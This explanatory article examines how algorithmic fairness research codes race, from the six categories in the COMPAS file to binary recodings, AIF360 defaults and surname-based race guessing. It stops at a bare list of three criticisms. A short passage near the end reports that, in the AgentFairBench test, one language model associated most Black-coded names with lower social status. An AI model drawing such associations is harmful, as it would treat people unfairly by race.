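# Coding race and ethnicity in algorithmic fairness datasets: two groups or many

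## Protected attributes, fairness measures and the datasets that record race

Algorithmic fairness research examines whether automated predictions and decisions treat groups of people differently, and how to correct them when they do. These systems may predict who will repay a loan, who earns a high income or who will commit another crime. To test one, a researcher needs its predictions, the actual outcomes and a record of each person's group. To record race and ethnicity, someone has to choose the categories and place people in them. Fairness research usually compares only two racial groups, even when the data contain five, six or nine.

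One of the field's standard datasets covers criminal defendants scored by COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that rates their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. The US news organization ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records and tested them for racial bias. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

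The race column in this file has six values. The counts below, for 6,172 defendants, come from the *Demo* in the documentation of Responsibly, a software package for fairness testing. The last column is calculated from the *Demo*'s table of scores by race.

| Race in the file | Defendants | Share of the file | Share with a score of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 | 51.4% | 57.6% |
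| Caucasian | 2,103 | 34.1% | 33.1% |
| Hispanic | 509 | 8.2% | 27.7% |
| Other | 343 | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.5% | 22.6% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.2% | 72.7% |

The disparity in scores depends on which groups the analyst compares. Black defendants received medium or high scores far more often than white defendants, and Hispanic defendants received them less often than either group. Native American defendants received them most often, at eight of only eleven people.

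### Protected attributes and coding

Race is the protected attribute in this test, meaning the characteristic the analyst uses to divide people into groups. The word "protected" comes from law. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, compared eight sources of human rights and anti-discrimination law, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to US fair-lending rules. Race or racial origin appears in all eight. Ethnic origin appears in fewer. US fair-lending law, for example, lists race, color and national origin, but not ethnic origin. Such lists name race as an attribute but don't specify which racial categories to use.

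A coding is the rule that turns the available information about a person's race or ethnicity into a value in the data. A binary coding has two values, such as white and non-white, while a multi-valued coding has three or more values with no natural order. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) applies both to the same census column, first comparing White with non-White adults and then White, Black and Asian adults. The census codes for those three groups, 1, 2 and 6, are only labels. A model that treated them as quantities would put Asian people three times as far along a meaningless scale as Black people.

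Many methods for correcting unfair models accept only a binary coding, with one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) points out that if the disadvantaged group includes some people who face little bias, the average for the whole group understates the bias against the rest.

### Three fairness measures for two groups

Most fairness measures compare a rate between groups, and the difference in that rate is the disparity. The three most common measures can all be calculated from ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants, which come from a somewhat larger file of 7,214 people with two years of follow-up.

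| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

In the formulas, A is the person's group, which is either a or b. Y is the outcome (1 if the person reoffended) and Ŷ is the prediction (1 for a medium or high score). P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of people in group a who received a prediction of 1.

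Demographic parity holds when both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The rate is 58.8% among Black defendants (2,174 of 3,696) and 34.8% among white defendants (854 of 2,454), a disparity of 24.0 percentage points. Some writers call demographic parity "statistical parity", including Ferrara (2026) in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. The measure does not take into account what people went on to do. In this file, 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants reoffended, so even a tool that predicted every case correctly would produce a disparity of 12 percentage points.

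Equal opportunity compares only the people for whom the positive prediction would have been right. It requires the same true positive rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Of the 1,901 Black defendants who reoffended, 1,369 (72.0%) had a medium or high score, compared with 505 of the 966 white defendants who reoffended (52.3%), a disparity of 19.7 percentage points. The name "equal opportunity" suits lending better than it suits courts. In lending, a positive prediction brings a benefit, and the measure compares how often creditworthy people in each group receive it. In court, the benefit is a low score, so an analyst who wants to keep that meaning has to swap the labels and compare defendants who did not reoffend. Among them, 55.2% of Black defendants and 76.5% of white defendants had a low score.

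Equalized odds requires equality on both sides, among people who reoffended and among people who did not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The case y = 1 is the same as equal opportunity. The case y = 0 compares false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders who had a medium or high score. That share was 44.8% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488), a disparity of 21.4 points. COMPAS therefore fails in both cases, because Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have a medium or high score whether or not they reoffended.

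A defender of the tool could use the same counts to calculate a different rate. Among people with a medium or high score, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended, which is much closer to equal. Defrance and colleagues note that definitions of fairness are often mathematically incompatible, so an analyst has to justify both the measure and the groups they choose.

### The datasets that record race

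Three data sources recur throughout this literature: Adult, COMPAS and a group of census tasks known as Folktables.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* dataset (1996) has 48,842 rows, one per person, and 14 features for predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. The repository gives the source only as the "1994 Census database". In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced it to the annual income supplement of the 1994 Current Population Survey, a Census Bureau survey of US households. Respondents reported their own race.

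Adult's race column has five values. In the training file's 32,561 rows, YData (2024) counted 27,816 White people (85.4%), 3,124 Black people (9.6%), 1,039 people in a joint Asian and Pacific Islander category (3.2%), 311 in a joint American Indian and Eskimo category (1.0%) and 271 under "Other" (0.8%). Adult has no column for Hispanic origin. The closest is the native country column, which includes values such as Mexico, Cuba and the Dominican Republic but cannot identify Hispanic people born in the United States.

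The income threshold also distorts comparisons by race. Ding and colleagues calculated that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, but at the 88th percentile among Black people. A model that predicted a low income for every Black person would be right about 88% of the time. A standard logistic regression reached 91.4% accuracy on Black people in Adult and 85% overall. The difference mostly reflects the choice of threshold, even though it looks like good treatment of a minority.

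The COMPAS file began with 18,610 people who received scores in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and the follow-up and matching requirements reduced these to the 7,214 and 6,172 in the tables above. The usual task is to predict a new offense within two years, but the file records arrests that led to a jail booking, so the outcome partly reflects whom the police arrest and where.

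ProPublica took each defendant's race from the Broward County Sheriff's Office's classifications. The dataset codes Hispanic as a race and has no separate column for ethnicity, so a defendant who is both Black and Hispanic can be listed as only one. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, lists this as a defect, along with the lack of a category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

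The small categories shrink further when a researcher sets records aside for testing. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023), the COMPAS training set had 4,328 rows, and the smallest of its six groups had six people. The outcome rate for that group was 0.83, or five of the six people.

Ding and colleagues built Folktables, a software package, to replace Adult. It draws prediction tasks from the public files of the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Recipients are legally required to answer. The sizes below are for the whole United States in 2018.

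| Task | Question | People included | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Is income above 50,000 dollars? | Workers over 16 | 1,664,500 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Does the person have public health insurance? | Under 65, income below 30,000 dollars | 1,138,289 |
| ACSMobility | Did the person live at the same address a year ago? | Ages 18 to 35 | 620,937 |
| ACSEmployment | Does the person have a job? | Ages 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 |
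| ACSTravelTime | Does the commute take over 20 minutes? | Workers over 16 | 1,466,648 |

All five tasks share one race column with nine codes. Six of them are White, Black or African American, Asian, Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander, Some Other Race, and Two or More Races. The other three divide the indigenous population into American Indian, Alaska Native, and people who named tribes from both groups or did not specify one.

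The number of people under each code depends on the state and year. For the 2018 income task in California, *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) reports 62% White, 17% Asian and 5% Black, which leaves about 16% for the other six codes. In data from twelve western states, *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* combined the smallest indigenous groups, and its smallest category then had 4,879 of the 214,054 people, which is enough for a usable estimate.

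None of the five tasks includes Hispanic origin among its features, although the survey records it separately from race. Researchers can add it back, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) did by giving everyone of Hispanic origin the value "Hispanic" and keeping the race code for everyone else. The result resembles the COMPAS column, with Hispanic as one value among the races.

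All three sources were still in use in 2026. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) tests its method on Adult and COMPAS, and *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* uses Folktables data from California. Habit explains part of this. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* counted 118 uses of Adult and 81 of COMPAS, far more than of any other dataset, and argued that influential early papers made them the default datasets on which later authors had to show results. It also relayed other researchers' advice not to demonstrate new methods on COMPAS at all, because results produced without knowledge of the courts can mislead. Simson and colleagues found that papers from 2023 followed much the same data practices as earlier ones, except that many had quickly adopted Folktables.

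### Confounders, mediators and counterfactuals

A disparity does not show how the difference arose. In the file of 6,172 defendants, Black defendants were 74% more likely than white defendants to have a medium or high score. ProPublica then fitted a regression, a statistical model that compares people who are alike in other recorded respects. With age, sex, prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending held fixed, the figure fell to 45%. The regression kept all six race values, and Hispanic defendants had lower estimated odds of a medium or high score than white defendants. How to interpret the 45% depends on how each of the other variables relates to race.

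Age is a plausible confounder, which in causal models of fairness means a variable that is associated with race and affects the outcome, here the score, but that race does not cause. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to have a medium or high score. If Black defendants in the county were younger on average, part of the gap in scores would come from age.

Prior offenses are more likely a mediator, a variable that race may affect and that in turn affects the outcome. Suppose the police arrest Black residents more often than white residents for the same conduct. Black defendants then arrive in court with longer records, which raise their scores. An analyst who holds prior offenses fixed removes this effect from the comparison. That is reasonable when testing whether COMPAS treats people with the same record alike, but it is a mistake when measuring how much being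 Black in Broward County raises a person's score, because biased arrests contribute to that increase.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened to the same person if something had been different. Suppose a 23-year-old Black defendant has three prior arrests and a score of 7. One counterfactual is the score he would have received if he were white and still had three arrests. Another lets the number of arrests change too, since a white man who behaved in the same way might have had only one. Nobody can observe either result, because the defendant has only one actual score, and some scholars doubt that race can be a cause in this sense at all. With six categories, the comparison is also ambiguous, because "if he were not Black" could mean if he were white, Hispanic or Asian, and the answer may differ for each.

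## How researchers reduce race to two groups

Most analysts never meet that ambiguity, because they reduce race to two groups before they start. They either delete the records of everyone else (filtering) or give several categories one label (merging). Four recipes recur in published work:

- keep only the Black and white records;
- merge everyone into white and non-white;
- merge everyone into Black and non-Black;
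- name one group as privileged and merge all the others into an unprivileged group.

If white people are the privileged group, the last recipe gives the same two groups as white and non-white.

### What each recipe does to the COMPAS file

In Responsibly's file of 6,172 defendants, 894 people (14.5%) are neither African-American nor Caucasian: 509 Hispanic, 343 "Other", 31 Asian and 11 Native American. The method used to reduce race to two groups determines whether they stay in the data and, if so, which group they join. The scores below are the earlier scores for each race, regrouped.

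| Recipe | Groups that remain | The other 894 people | Share with a score of 5 or more | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Black and white | 3,175 Black, 2,103 white | Leave the data | 57.6% and 33.1% | 24.5 points |
| White and non-white | 4,069 non-white, 2,103 white | Join Black defendants | 50.5% and 33.1% | 17.4 points |
| Black and non-Black | 3,175 Black, 2,997 non-Black | Join white defendants | 57.6% and 30.8% | 26.8 points |

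The tool and its scores are the same in every row. Of the 894 defendants who are neither Black nor white, 25.3% had a medium or high score, a lower rate than among white defendants. Grouping them with Black defendants lowers that group's rate and shrinks the disparity by seven points, while grouping them with white defendants widens the disparity.

Merging groups keeps everyone in the total, but a small group then has little effect on the result. If the eight Native American defendants with medium or high scores had received low scores, the non-white rate would have fallen only from 50.5% to 50.3%.

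Published papers use both methods. Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, kept only the 5,278 Black and white records in COMPAS. Kobayashi and Nakao (2020), in *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias*, grouped the COMPAS records into 2,100 white and 4,067 non-white. Their total is five short of the full file because they also removed records with unknown values.

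Filtering can cause problems when someone later applies the model to people from the excluded groups. Günlük and Lawless build models from short, readable rules, and they replaced the race column with one recording whether the defendant was African-American. One rule from their fairness-constrained model predicts a new offense if the defendant is not Black, is under 45 and has a high COMPAS score. In their filtered data, every defendant who was not Black was white. In a real court, the "not Black" condition would also include Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants, who were absent from the training data.

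When researchers merge racial groups, the same label can describe different people in different datasets. Kobayashi and Nakao also merged the groups in Adult, leaving 38,903 white and 6,319 non-white people. Hispanic defendants make up about an eighth of the non-white group in COMPAS, but in Adult, Hispanic people who reported being White count as white. Asian and Pacific Islander people make up about 22% of the non-white group in Adult's training file, while Asian people make up under 1% of that group in COMPAS. So a method that reduces the gap between white and non-white people in both datasets has helped two quite different groups.

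### How common binary coding is

Two surveys have counted these choices. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) studied 60 papers from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading conference in the field. They included papers from 2018 to 2020 that dealt with race and had a fairness-related word in the abstract, but left out extended abstracts, which have little room for explanation. Abdu read each paper line by line and recorded its racial categories, its treatment of multiracial people and any reason for the choice.

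Of the 60 papers, 24 mentioned race only as an example or discussed it without defining categories. Another 12 left the categories abstract, for whoever applies the algorithm to fill in. The remaining 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes between them. Eleven papers compared Black and white people, three compared white and non-white people, and two compared Black and non-Black people. Eight used more than two racial categories and two used skin tone instead. These counts total more than 24 because four papers used several schemes.

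The eight papers with more categories did not agree on them either. They used nine schemes, all of which included Black and white. Seven included a Hispanic group and five an Asian one. None of the papers in the survey used the exact categories of the US census. One paper reported results for seven categories, then for five, then for Black and white only. Abdu and colleagues could not tell whether that paper's "Other" group had absorbed the Asian and Hispanic people missing from the five-category version.

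Only three of the 24 papers disclosed how they classified multiracial people. One labeled them "mixed", another put them under "other" and the third excluded them. In a comparison of Black and white people, someone with one Black and one white parent could reasonably count as Black, count in both groups or be excluded. Readers of the other 21 papers can't tell which of these happened, or whether the question arose.

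Thirteen of the 60 papers gave some reason for their categories, including nine of the 24 with specific categories. Abdu and colleagues make no claim about papers outside their sample, and they note that some authors may have had reasons they did not write down.

Simson and colleagues covered more venues than the survey by Abdu and colleagues, but examined the treatment of race in only one dataset, COMPAS. Their collection of 142 papers runs from 2014 to June 2021 and includes the major machine learning conferences as well as FAccT, so it probably shares some papers with that survey. Sixty-nine of the papers used COMPAS. The team searched these papers, their appendices and any published code for how race was treated, and could reconstruct it for 59.

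Of those 59 papers, 38 filtered the data, 20 merged categories and one kept all six. Fifty-three, or 90%, ended with two groups. The team counted eight ways of processing the race column. Only the paper that kept all six categories left Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

The share of binary codings is higher here than in the FAccT survey, where at most 16 of the 24 papers used one. This may be because many researchers use COMPAS as a familiar dataset for demonstrating a new method and are not mainly studying the people in it.

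Neither survey shows whether the practice has become less common since mid-2021. Simson and colleagues checked papers from 2023 and recorded which datasets and protected attributes each used, but not how it coded race. Individual papers show that binary coding continues. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) restricts COMPAS to African-American and Caucasian people, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the same two groups. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) codes everyone in COMPAS as Caucasian or non-Caucasian. There are exceptions, such as Ferrara, who kept all six race values in COMPAS and all five in Adult.

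### Two-group coding in software

A researcher may use a binary coding without choosing one, because the software supplies it. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) is an open-source IBM toolkit of fairness measures and correction methods. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced it, lists as one goal a common platform where researchers can share and benchmark their algorithms. The toolkit's defaults can therefore spread to many papers.

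According to the AIF360 documentation, the toolkit's standard routine for preparing a dataset converts each protected attribute to 1 for privileged and 0 for unprivileged. The default race groups are White and Non-white for Adult, and Caucasian and Not Caucasian for COMPAS, with the white group privileged in both. The privileged sex is male in Adult, where the favorable outcome is a high income, and female in COMPAS, where the favorable outcome is not reoffending.

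A comment in the AIF360 source code describes the toolkit's selection of COMPAS rows as the same preprocessing that ProPublica used. The row selection does match ProPublica's, but the two-value race column comes from AIF360.

The toolkit also has a second function for loading COMPAS, which leaves the race column unchanged by default. If the user turns on the "binary_race" option, the function keeps only the white and Black defendants. Two researchers can therefore both report that they used COMPAS from AIF360 but have different people in their data. Kobayashi and Nakao built their method on the toolkit and compared white with non-white defendants. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* uses the toolkit's datasets "for reproducibility" and compares African-American with Caucasian defendants.

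Other sources distribute data already reduced to two groups. OpenML, a site for sharing machine learning datasets, has a copy of COMPAS with 5,278 rows and only two race columns, African-American and Caucasian. A researcher using this copy would need the original data to restore the other 894 people. mlr3fairness' *COMPAS Dataset*, part of a package for the R programming language, keeps the full 6,172 records but also offers a ready-made prediction task with only the two largest groups. TIB's *COMPAS Dataset*, a catalogue entry, describes the data as 6,167 samples with a binary race attribute, white and non-white, so someone who read only that entry would think the county had recorded only those two groups.

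### The reasons for using two groups

The reasons that Abdu and colleagues collected fall into five types, and some papers gave more than one. Five papers cited the categories' relevance to the setting they studied. Four cited earlier work, four cited the available data, and four cited technical limits. Three cited general scientific principles such as consistency.

The available data can justify how a paper codes race. One paper combined race and ethnicity because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had recorded them in one field. Another chose the categories that court records applied most consistently. Neither reason explains a binary coding of COMPAS, whose race column has six values.

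Technical limits lead some researchers to use two groups. Abdu and colleagues quote Friedler and colleagues, who compared fairness methods in 2019 and found that some accepted only a binary attribute. For those methods, Friedler's team coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0. Computing time can also lead researchers to use fewer groups. In another 2019 paper, Kearns and colleagues wanted to check every possible subgroup for unfair treatment, and kept the search manageable by treating only two attributes as protected, the percentages of white and of Black people in each community.

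Angelozzi and Arcolezi (July 2026) make the same argument in *Where to Intervene?*, a benchmark that tests whether fairness methods still work on models trained with synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones while protecting people's privacy. They removed every COMPAS defendant who was neither African-American nor Caucasian, which left 5,050 records. They justify binary coding partly by calling it the field's dominant and most mature setting. They also note that AIF360, on which they built the benchmark, supports binary protected attributes for all its correction methods. They add that two of the methods require labels of 0 or 1, but this requirement applies to the outcome the model predicts, not to the number of racial groups.

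That is a practical reason for a researcher who wants to compare many existing methods under the same conditions, but a weaker one for someone who designs a new method. Günlük and Lawless present their fairness constraints for two groups "for simplicity" and call the extension to more groups straightforward, with the number of constraints growing in proportion to the number of groups. They still used two groups when they tested on COMPAS. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* reduces race to two values but treats age, another protected attribute, as a continuous variable in the same analysis.

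More groups can still make the data harder to analyze. Kobayashi and Nakao's method compares every pair of groups, and their four groups (white and non-white, male and female) make six pairs. Using all six COMPAS races and two sexes would make 12 groups and 66 pairs, and some of the groups would have very few people.

Even when a correction algorithm accepts only two values for race, an analyst can report results for more groups. The analyst can merge the categories to run the algorithm and then calculate error rates for each of the original six groups, which takes one extra column in the test data. The analyst also has to choose which two groups to use, since a binary algorithm runs equally well on Black and white, white and non-white, or Black and non-Black.

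Small samples are a more serious obstacle, but they don't affect all 894 people equally. By the usual formula, the share of Hispanic defendants with medium or high scores, 27.7%, has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The margin is about 15 points for the 31 Asian defendants and about 26 for the 11 Native American defendants. There is too little data on these last two groups, 42 people in all, but sample size is a poor reason to remove or merge the 509 Hispanic defendants.

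The problem gets worse when a researcher holds back a fifth of the file for testing, because the test set would then have about 102 Hispanic defendants and a margin of error near 9 points. Kobayashi and Nakao used five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the split five times so that every record is in the test set once. An analyst who pools the five sets of predictions can use all 509 Hispanic defendants. Simson and colleagues accept that results for small groups can be unstable and see no easy way around it. They recommend reporting the uncertainty and object to removing the groups. Researchers can also address the concern by merging some categories while keeping more than two. Abdu and colleagues quote a paper whose researchers combined rare groups in Twitter data "for the sake of more robust statistical comparisons" and still had five values.

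Some researchers filter the data to keep their results comparable with earlier work. Günlük and Lawless kept only Black and white defendants because they were following the method of a 2017 paper by Zafar and colleagues. A shared coding would help readers compare methods, but the field doesn't have one, though a researcher who changes the coding alone may still get results that are hard to compare with other papers. Simson and colleagues found eight ways of processing race, and even papers that process it the same way can keep different records. The filtered file has 5,278 records in one paper and 5,050 in another. Such differences can change which method looks fairest. Researchers who want comparability can report the older binary result next to one for all the groups.

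The best reason for comparing Black and white people is that the comparison matters in itself. In the United States, slavery, segregation and later discriminatory policies set Black people apart from white people in law and in practice, and ProPublica's investigation was about the disparity between these two groups. Abdu and colleagues accept that different settings may call for different categories, so they don't treat every inconsistency between papers as a fault. However, this reason does not support merging Black people with other non-white groups. Coding Black defendants as "non-white" gives a disparity of 17.4 points, while comparing them directly with white defendants gives 24.5.

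Comparisons with other groups matter too. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applied three methods for estimating causal effects to the COMPAS data and found bias against both Black and Hispanic people. A simple regression was also less accurate for Hispanic people (82%) than for everyone else (88%). ProPublica's regression had suggested the opposite about bias, with lower odds for Hispanic than for white defendants. The two analyses used different methods and may not have compared Hispanic defendants with the same people. Researchers need the 509 Hispanic records to work out which analysis is right, but the most common way of preparing the data deletes them.

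## What a race column measures, and what it means to call race socially constructed

A researcher who keeps the 509 Hispanic defendants in the COMPAS data still doesn't know what "Hispanic" means there. The sheriff's staff who recorded it may have asked each defendant, copied another agency's record or judged by appearance. Jeff Larson, who co-wrote ProPublica's analysis, did not know which when Hanna, Denton and colleagues contacted him for *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Practice varies between police forces. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studies incarceration in Wisconsin, told them that a person's recorded race can change from record to record even within a single jurisdiction.

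### The different things a race column can record

Hanna and colleagues adapt a list by the sociologist Wendy Roth, who treats race as several variables that can differ for the same person. For each variable, the list gives a way of measuring it and the questions it can help answer.

| What the column may record | How researchers collect it | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity, in the person's own words | An open question | Voting, social networks, political attitudes |
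| Self-classification, the box a person ticks | A form with fixed options | Population change, rates of disease |
| Perceived race, which an observer assigns | An interviewer's judgment, at first sight or after a conversation | Discrimination, racial profiling, criminal justice |
| Reflected race, which people believe others assign to them | "What race do most people think you are?" | People's sense of being discriminated against |
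| Physical appearance | Skin color, hair, facial features | Discrimination, health care |

The race columns in Adult and Folktables record self-classification. An employer who discriminates acts on perceived race, which neither dataset contains. Race in an official record, as in COMPAS, could be self-classified or perceived, depending on who filled it in and how.

Ancestry also differs from race. Among people asked about both in *Race, Ethnicity and Ancestry in Unrelated Transplant Matching*, 19% named several geographic ancestries but only 7% named several races. The most common mismatch was reporting American Indian ancestry but not American Indian race.

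Some datasets have no record of race. US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants about it, except for mortgages, so regulators and companies guess it from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) traces the method from federal auto-lending cases that began in 2013 to new rules for insurers in Colorado and New York.

The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two facts from the census. P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r. P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in area g. The estimated probability that a person with that surname and address belongs to race r is

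P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all the racial groups. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a neighborhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans but 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. A resident with that surname then has an estimated two-thirds chance of being Black. If the same person moved to a neighborhood with the opposite proportions, the estimate would drop to one third. Analysts often go on to assign the most likely race as if it were certain.

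### How often the measures disagree

Four papers compare different measures of the same people's race. *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* (Zajdel, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey that asked 23,010 people in US prisons for their race and then how other people would describe it. *Socially-assigned race and health*, a review, reports the same kind of comparison from a national health survey. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compares observers' entries with self-reports for about 966,000 people in Department of Veterans Affairs records. Xin and colleagues guessed the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their first names, surnames and addresses, and checked the guesses against their voter registrations.

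Each percentage below is the share of people in a self-reported group who are in the same group under the second measure. The last column is calculated from the counts in the voter study.

| Self-reported group | Prisoners: how others see them | Health survey: how others see them | Veterans: observer's entry | Voters: guess from name and address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.3% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 91.0% |
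| Black | 83.7% | 96.3% | 94.0% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 37.3% | 63.0% | 86.0% | 79.5% |
| Asian | 47.3% | – | 35.3% (with Pacific Islanders) | 56.9% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 23.1% | – | 31.8% | – |

Black and white Americans' own answers about their race mostly match other people's judgments. This is an argument for a Black-white comparison, which relies on the two most dependable labels. The other groups that a multi-valued coding includes have much less dependable labels. Of the 2,272 veterans whom observers recorded as American Indian, only 1,100 described themselves that way.

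The low figure for Latino prisoners may partly reflect the questionnaire. Prisoners reported their own Latino origin in a separate question, but reported how others see them one category at a time. A man who thinks others see him as both white and Latino could therefore count as Latino on the first measure and multiracial on the second. About half of the Latino prisoners did count as multiracial on the second measure. Still, the gap is also large in the health survey, where 26.8% of Latino respondents and 47.6% of American Indians said that others took them for white. In a white and non-white coding, these people move from non-white to white when the analyst switches from self-reported to perceived race.

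Officials make similar errors. In New Mexico, *Error and bias in race and ethnicity descriptions in medical examiner records* found that death investigators missed 25.62% of the people whose next of kin called them Hispanic or Latino, and wrongly applied the label to 1.95% of everyone else. If Broward County's staff also judged by sight, some of the "Caucasian" defendants in COMPAS would call themselves Hispanic. Hospitals also record race incorrectly, even though they can ask the family. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* surveyed 4,333 parents and found the wrong race on file for as many as one child in five in one health system and one in nine in two others.

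The choice of measure can change a study's findings. Zajdel and colleagues describe earlier research in which Latinos and American Indians who said others saw them as white reported better health than those who said others saw them as they saw themselves. Among prisoners, however, those who thought others saw them as Latino had fewer chronic illnesses than those who thought others saw them as white, even after the analysis adjusted for self-reported race. But identifying as Latino no longer made a clear difference once the analysis included how prisoners thought others saw them.

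### What a guessed race does to a disparity

For Black people, guesses from names and addresses are much less reliable than the judgments of human observers. Black and white Americans share many surnames, largely because of slavery, so the method relies heavily on addresses to tell them apart. Of the 433,825 voters who registered as Black, the method labeled only 64.7% as Black and labeled 140,072 as white. The 73.9% accuracy that Xin and colleagues report for Black voters is the share of people labeled Black who had registered as Black.

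To see the effect on a disparity, the team gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex, always for the same standard driver and car. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters'. A labeled group is a mixture, however, and its average is

average for label j = Σ (number of people from group k with label j × average for group k) / (number of people with label j)

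where the sum runs over the self-reported groups k. The 379,681 people labeled Black included 82,036 white voters, who bring that group's average down to $2.08 above the true white average. The Black voters and others labeled white bring the "white" average up by $0.37. This mixing alone would reduce the gap from $2.66 to $1.71.

When Xin and colleagues used the actual premiums with the guessed labels, the gap was $3.42, larger than the true one. The guesses are more likely to mislabel a Black voter as white in a mostly white ZIP code, and a white voter as Black in a mostly Black one. The labels therefore partly reflect the neighborhood, and so do the premiums. With age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment held fixed, the guessed labels still gave a gap of $2.27, compared with $1.74 using self-reported race. Premiums that depend on ZIP codes are a hard test for guesses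 based on addresses, and the distortion could be smaller for outcomes less tied to where people live.

Names used on their own to indicate race can also suggest social status. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, asked four language models what its sample names suggested. All four identified the intended race every time. One also associated 93% of the Black-coded names with lower social status, while another associated none of them with it. A test that changes only the name may therefore change the apparent status as well as the race, and its results can't show which of the two a model reacted to.

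### What "socially constructed" means

Researchers who call race socially constructed mean that people created the categories through law, institutions and custom, and could have drawn them differently. They don't mean that race is imaginary or has no effect on people's lives.

The US census, for example, counted some people of mixed descent as "mulatto" in 1870 and 1880 (Benthall and Haynes, 2019, *Racial categories in machine learning*). It added "quadroon" in 1890 for people with one-fourth Black ancestry, used only "Negro" in 1900, brought "mulatto" back for 1910 and 1920, and dropped it for good in 1930. From then on the census followed the "one-drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person Negro. A woman with a white father and a mulatto mother could thus be mulatto in 1920 and Negro in 1930, although nothing about her family or appearance had changed. A researcher who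 codes someone with one Black and one white parent as Black follows much the same rule, perhaps without knowing it.

Census interviewers decided each person's race until 1960, when people began to choose for themselves. Figures from before and after that change can share a category name, but the earlier ones measure perceived race and the later ones measure self-classification.

Categories also vary by country. Studies in New Zealand use Māori, Pacific, Asian and European groups. Benthall and Haynes note that a Latin American of European descent can become Hispanic by moving to the United States. They also cite research that found Latin American countries with a history of slavery commonly use a Black category, while other countries in the region organize their categories more around Indigenous identity.

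A person's recorded race may change because of events in their life. The sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found that Americans' racial classification could shift after they went to prison or received welfare. Other researchers argued that these shifts were only errors in the survey data. If Saperstein and Penner are right, a criminal record can influence the race column as well as the risk score, so an analyst can't assume recorded race was fixed before everything else in the file.

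These categories still have real effects. Benthall and Haynes cite a large study of incomes across generations, in which Black children had lower rates of upward mobility than white children, even when they grew up on the same block, attended the same school and had two parents with similar income, education and wealth. The gap came entirely from differences between Black and white boys.

In prison, a racial label can govern daily life. Zajdel and colleagues describe an intake process in which staff and prisoner negotiate a racial classification, and the staff's choice prevails if they disagree. In some prisons, a man who needs a hygiene kit must then request it through the representative of his assigned racial group.

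### Three criticisms of the race column

Critics of race data in fairness research make three claims that are easy to run together:

- The categories are too coarse.
- The column measures the wrong aspect of race.
- Race is a relation of unequal status between groups, and not a trait that each person has.

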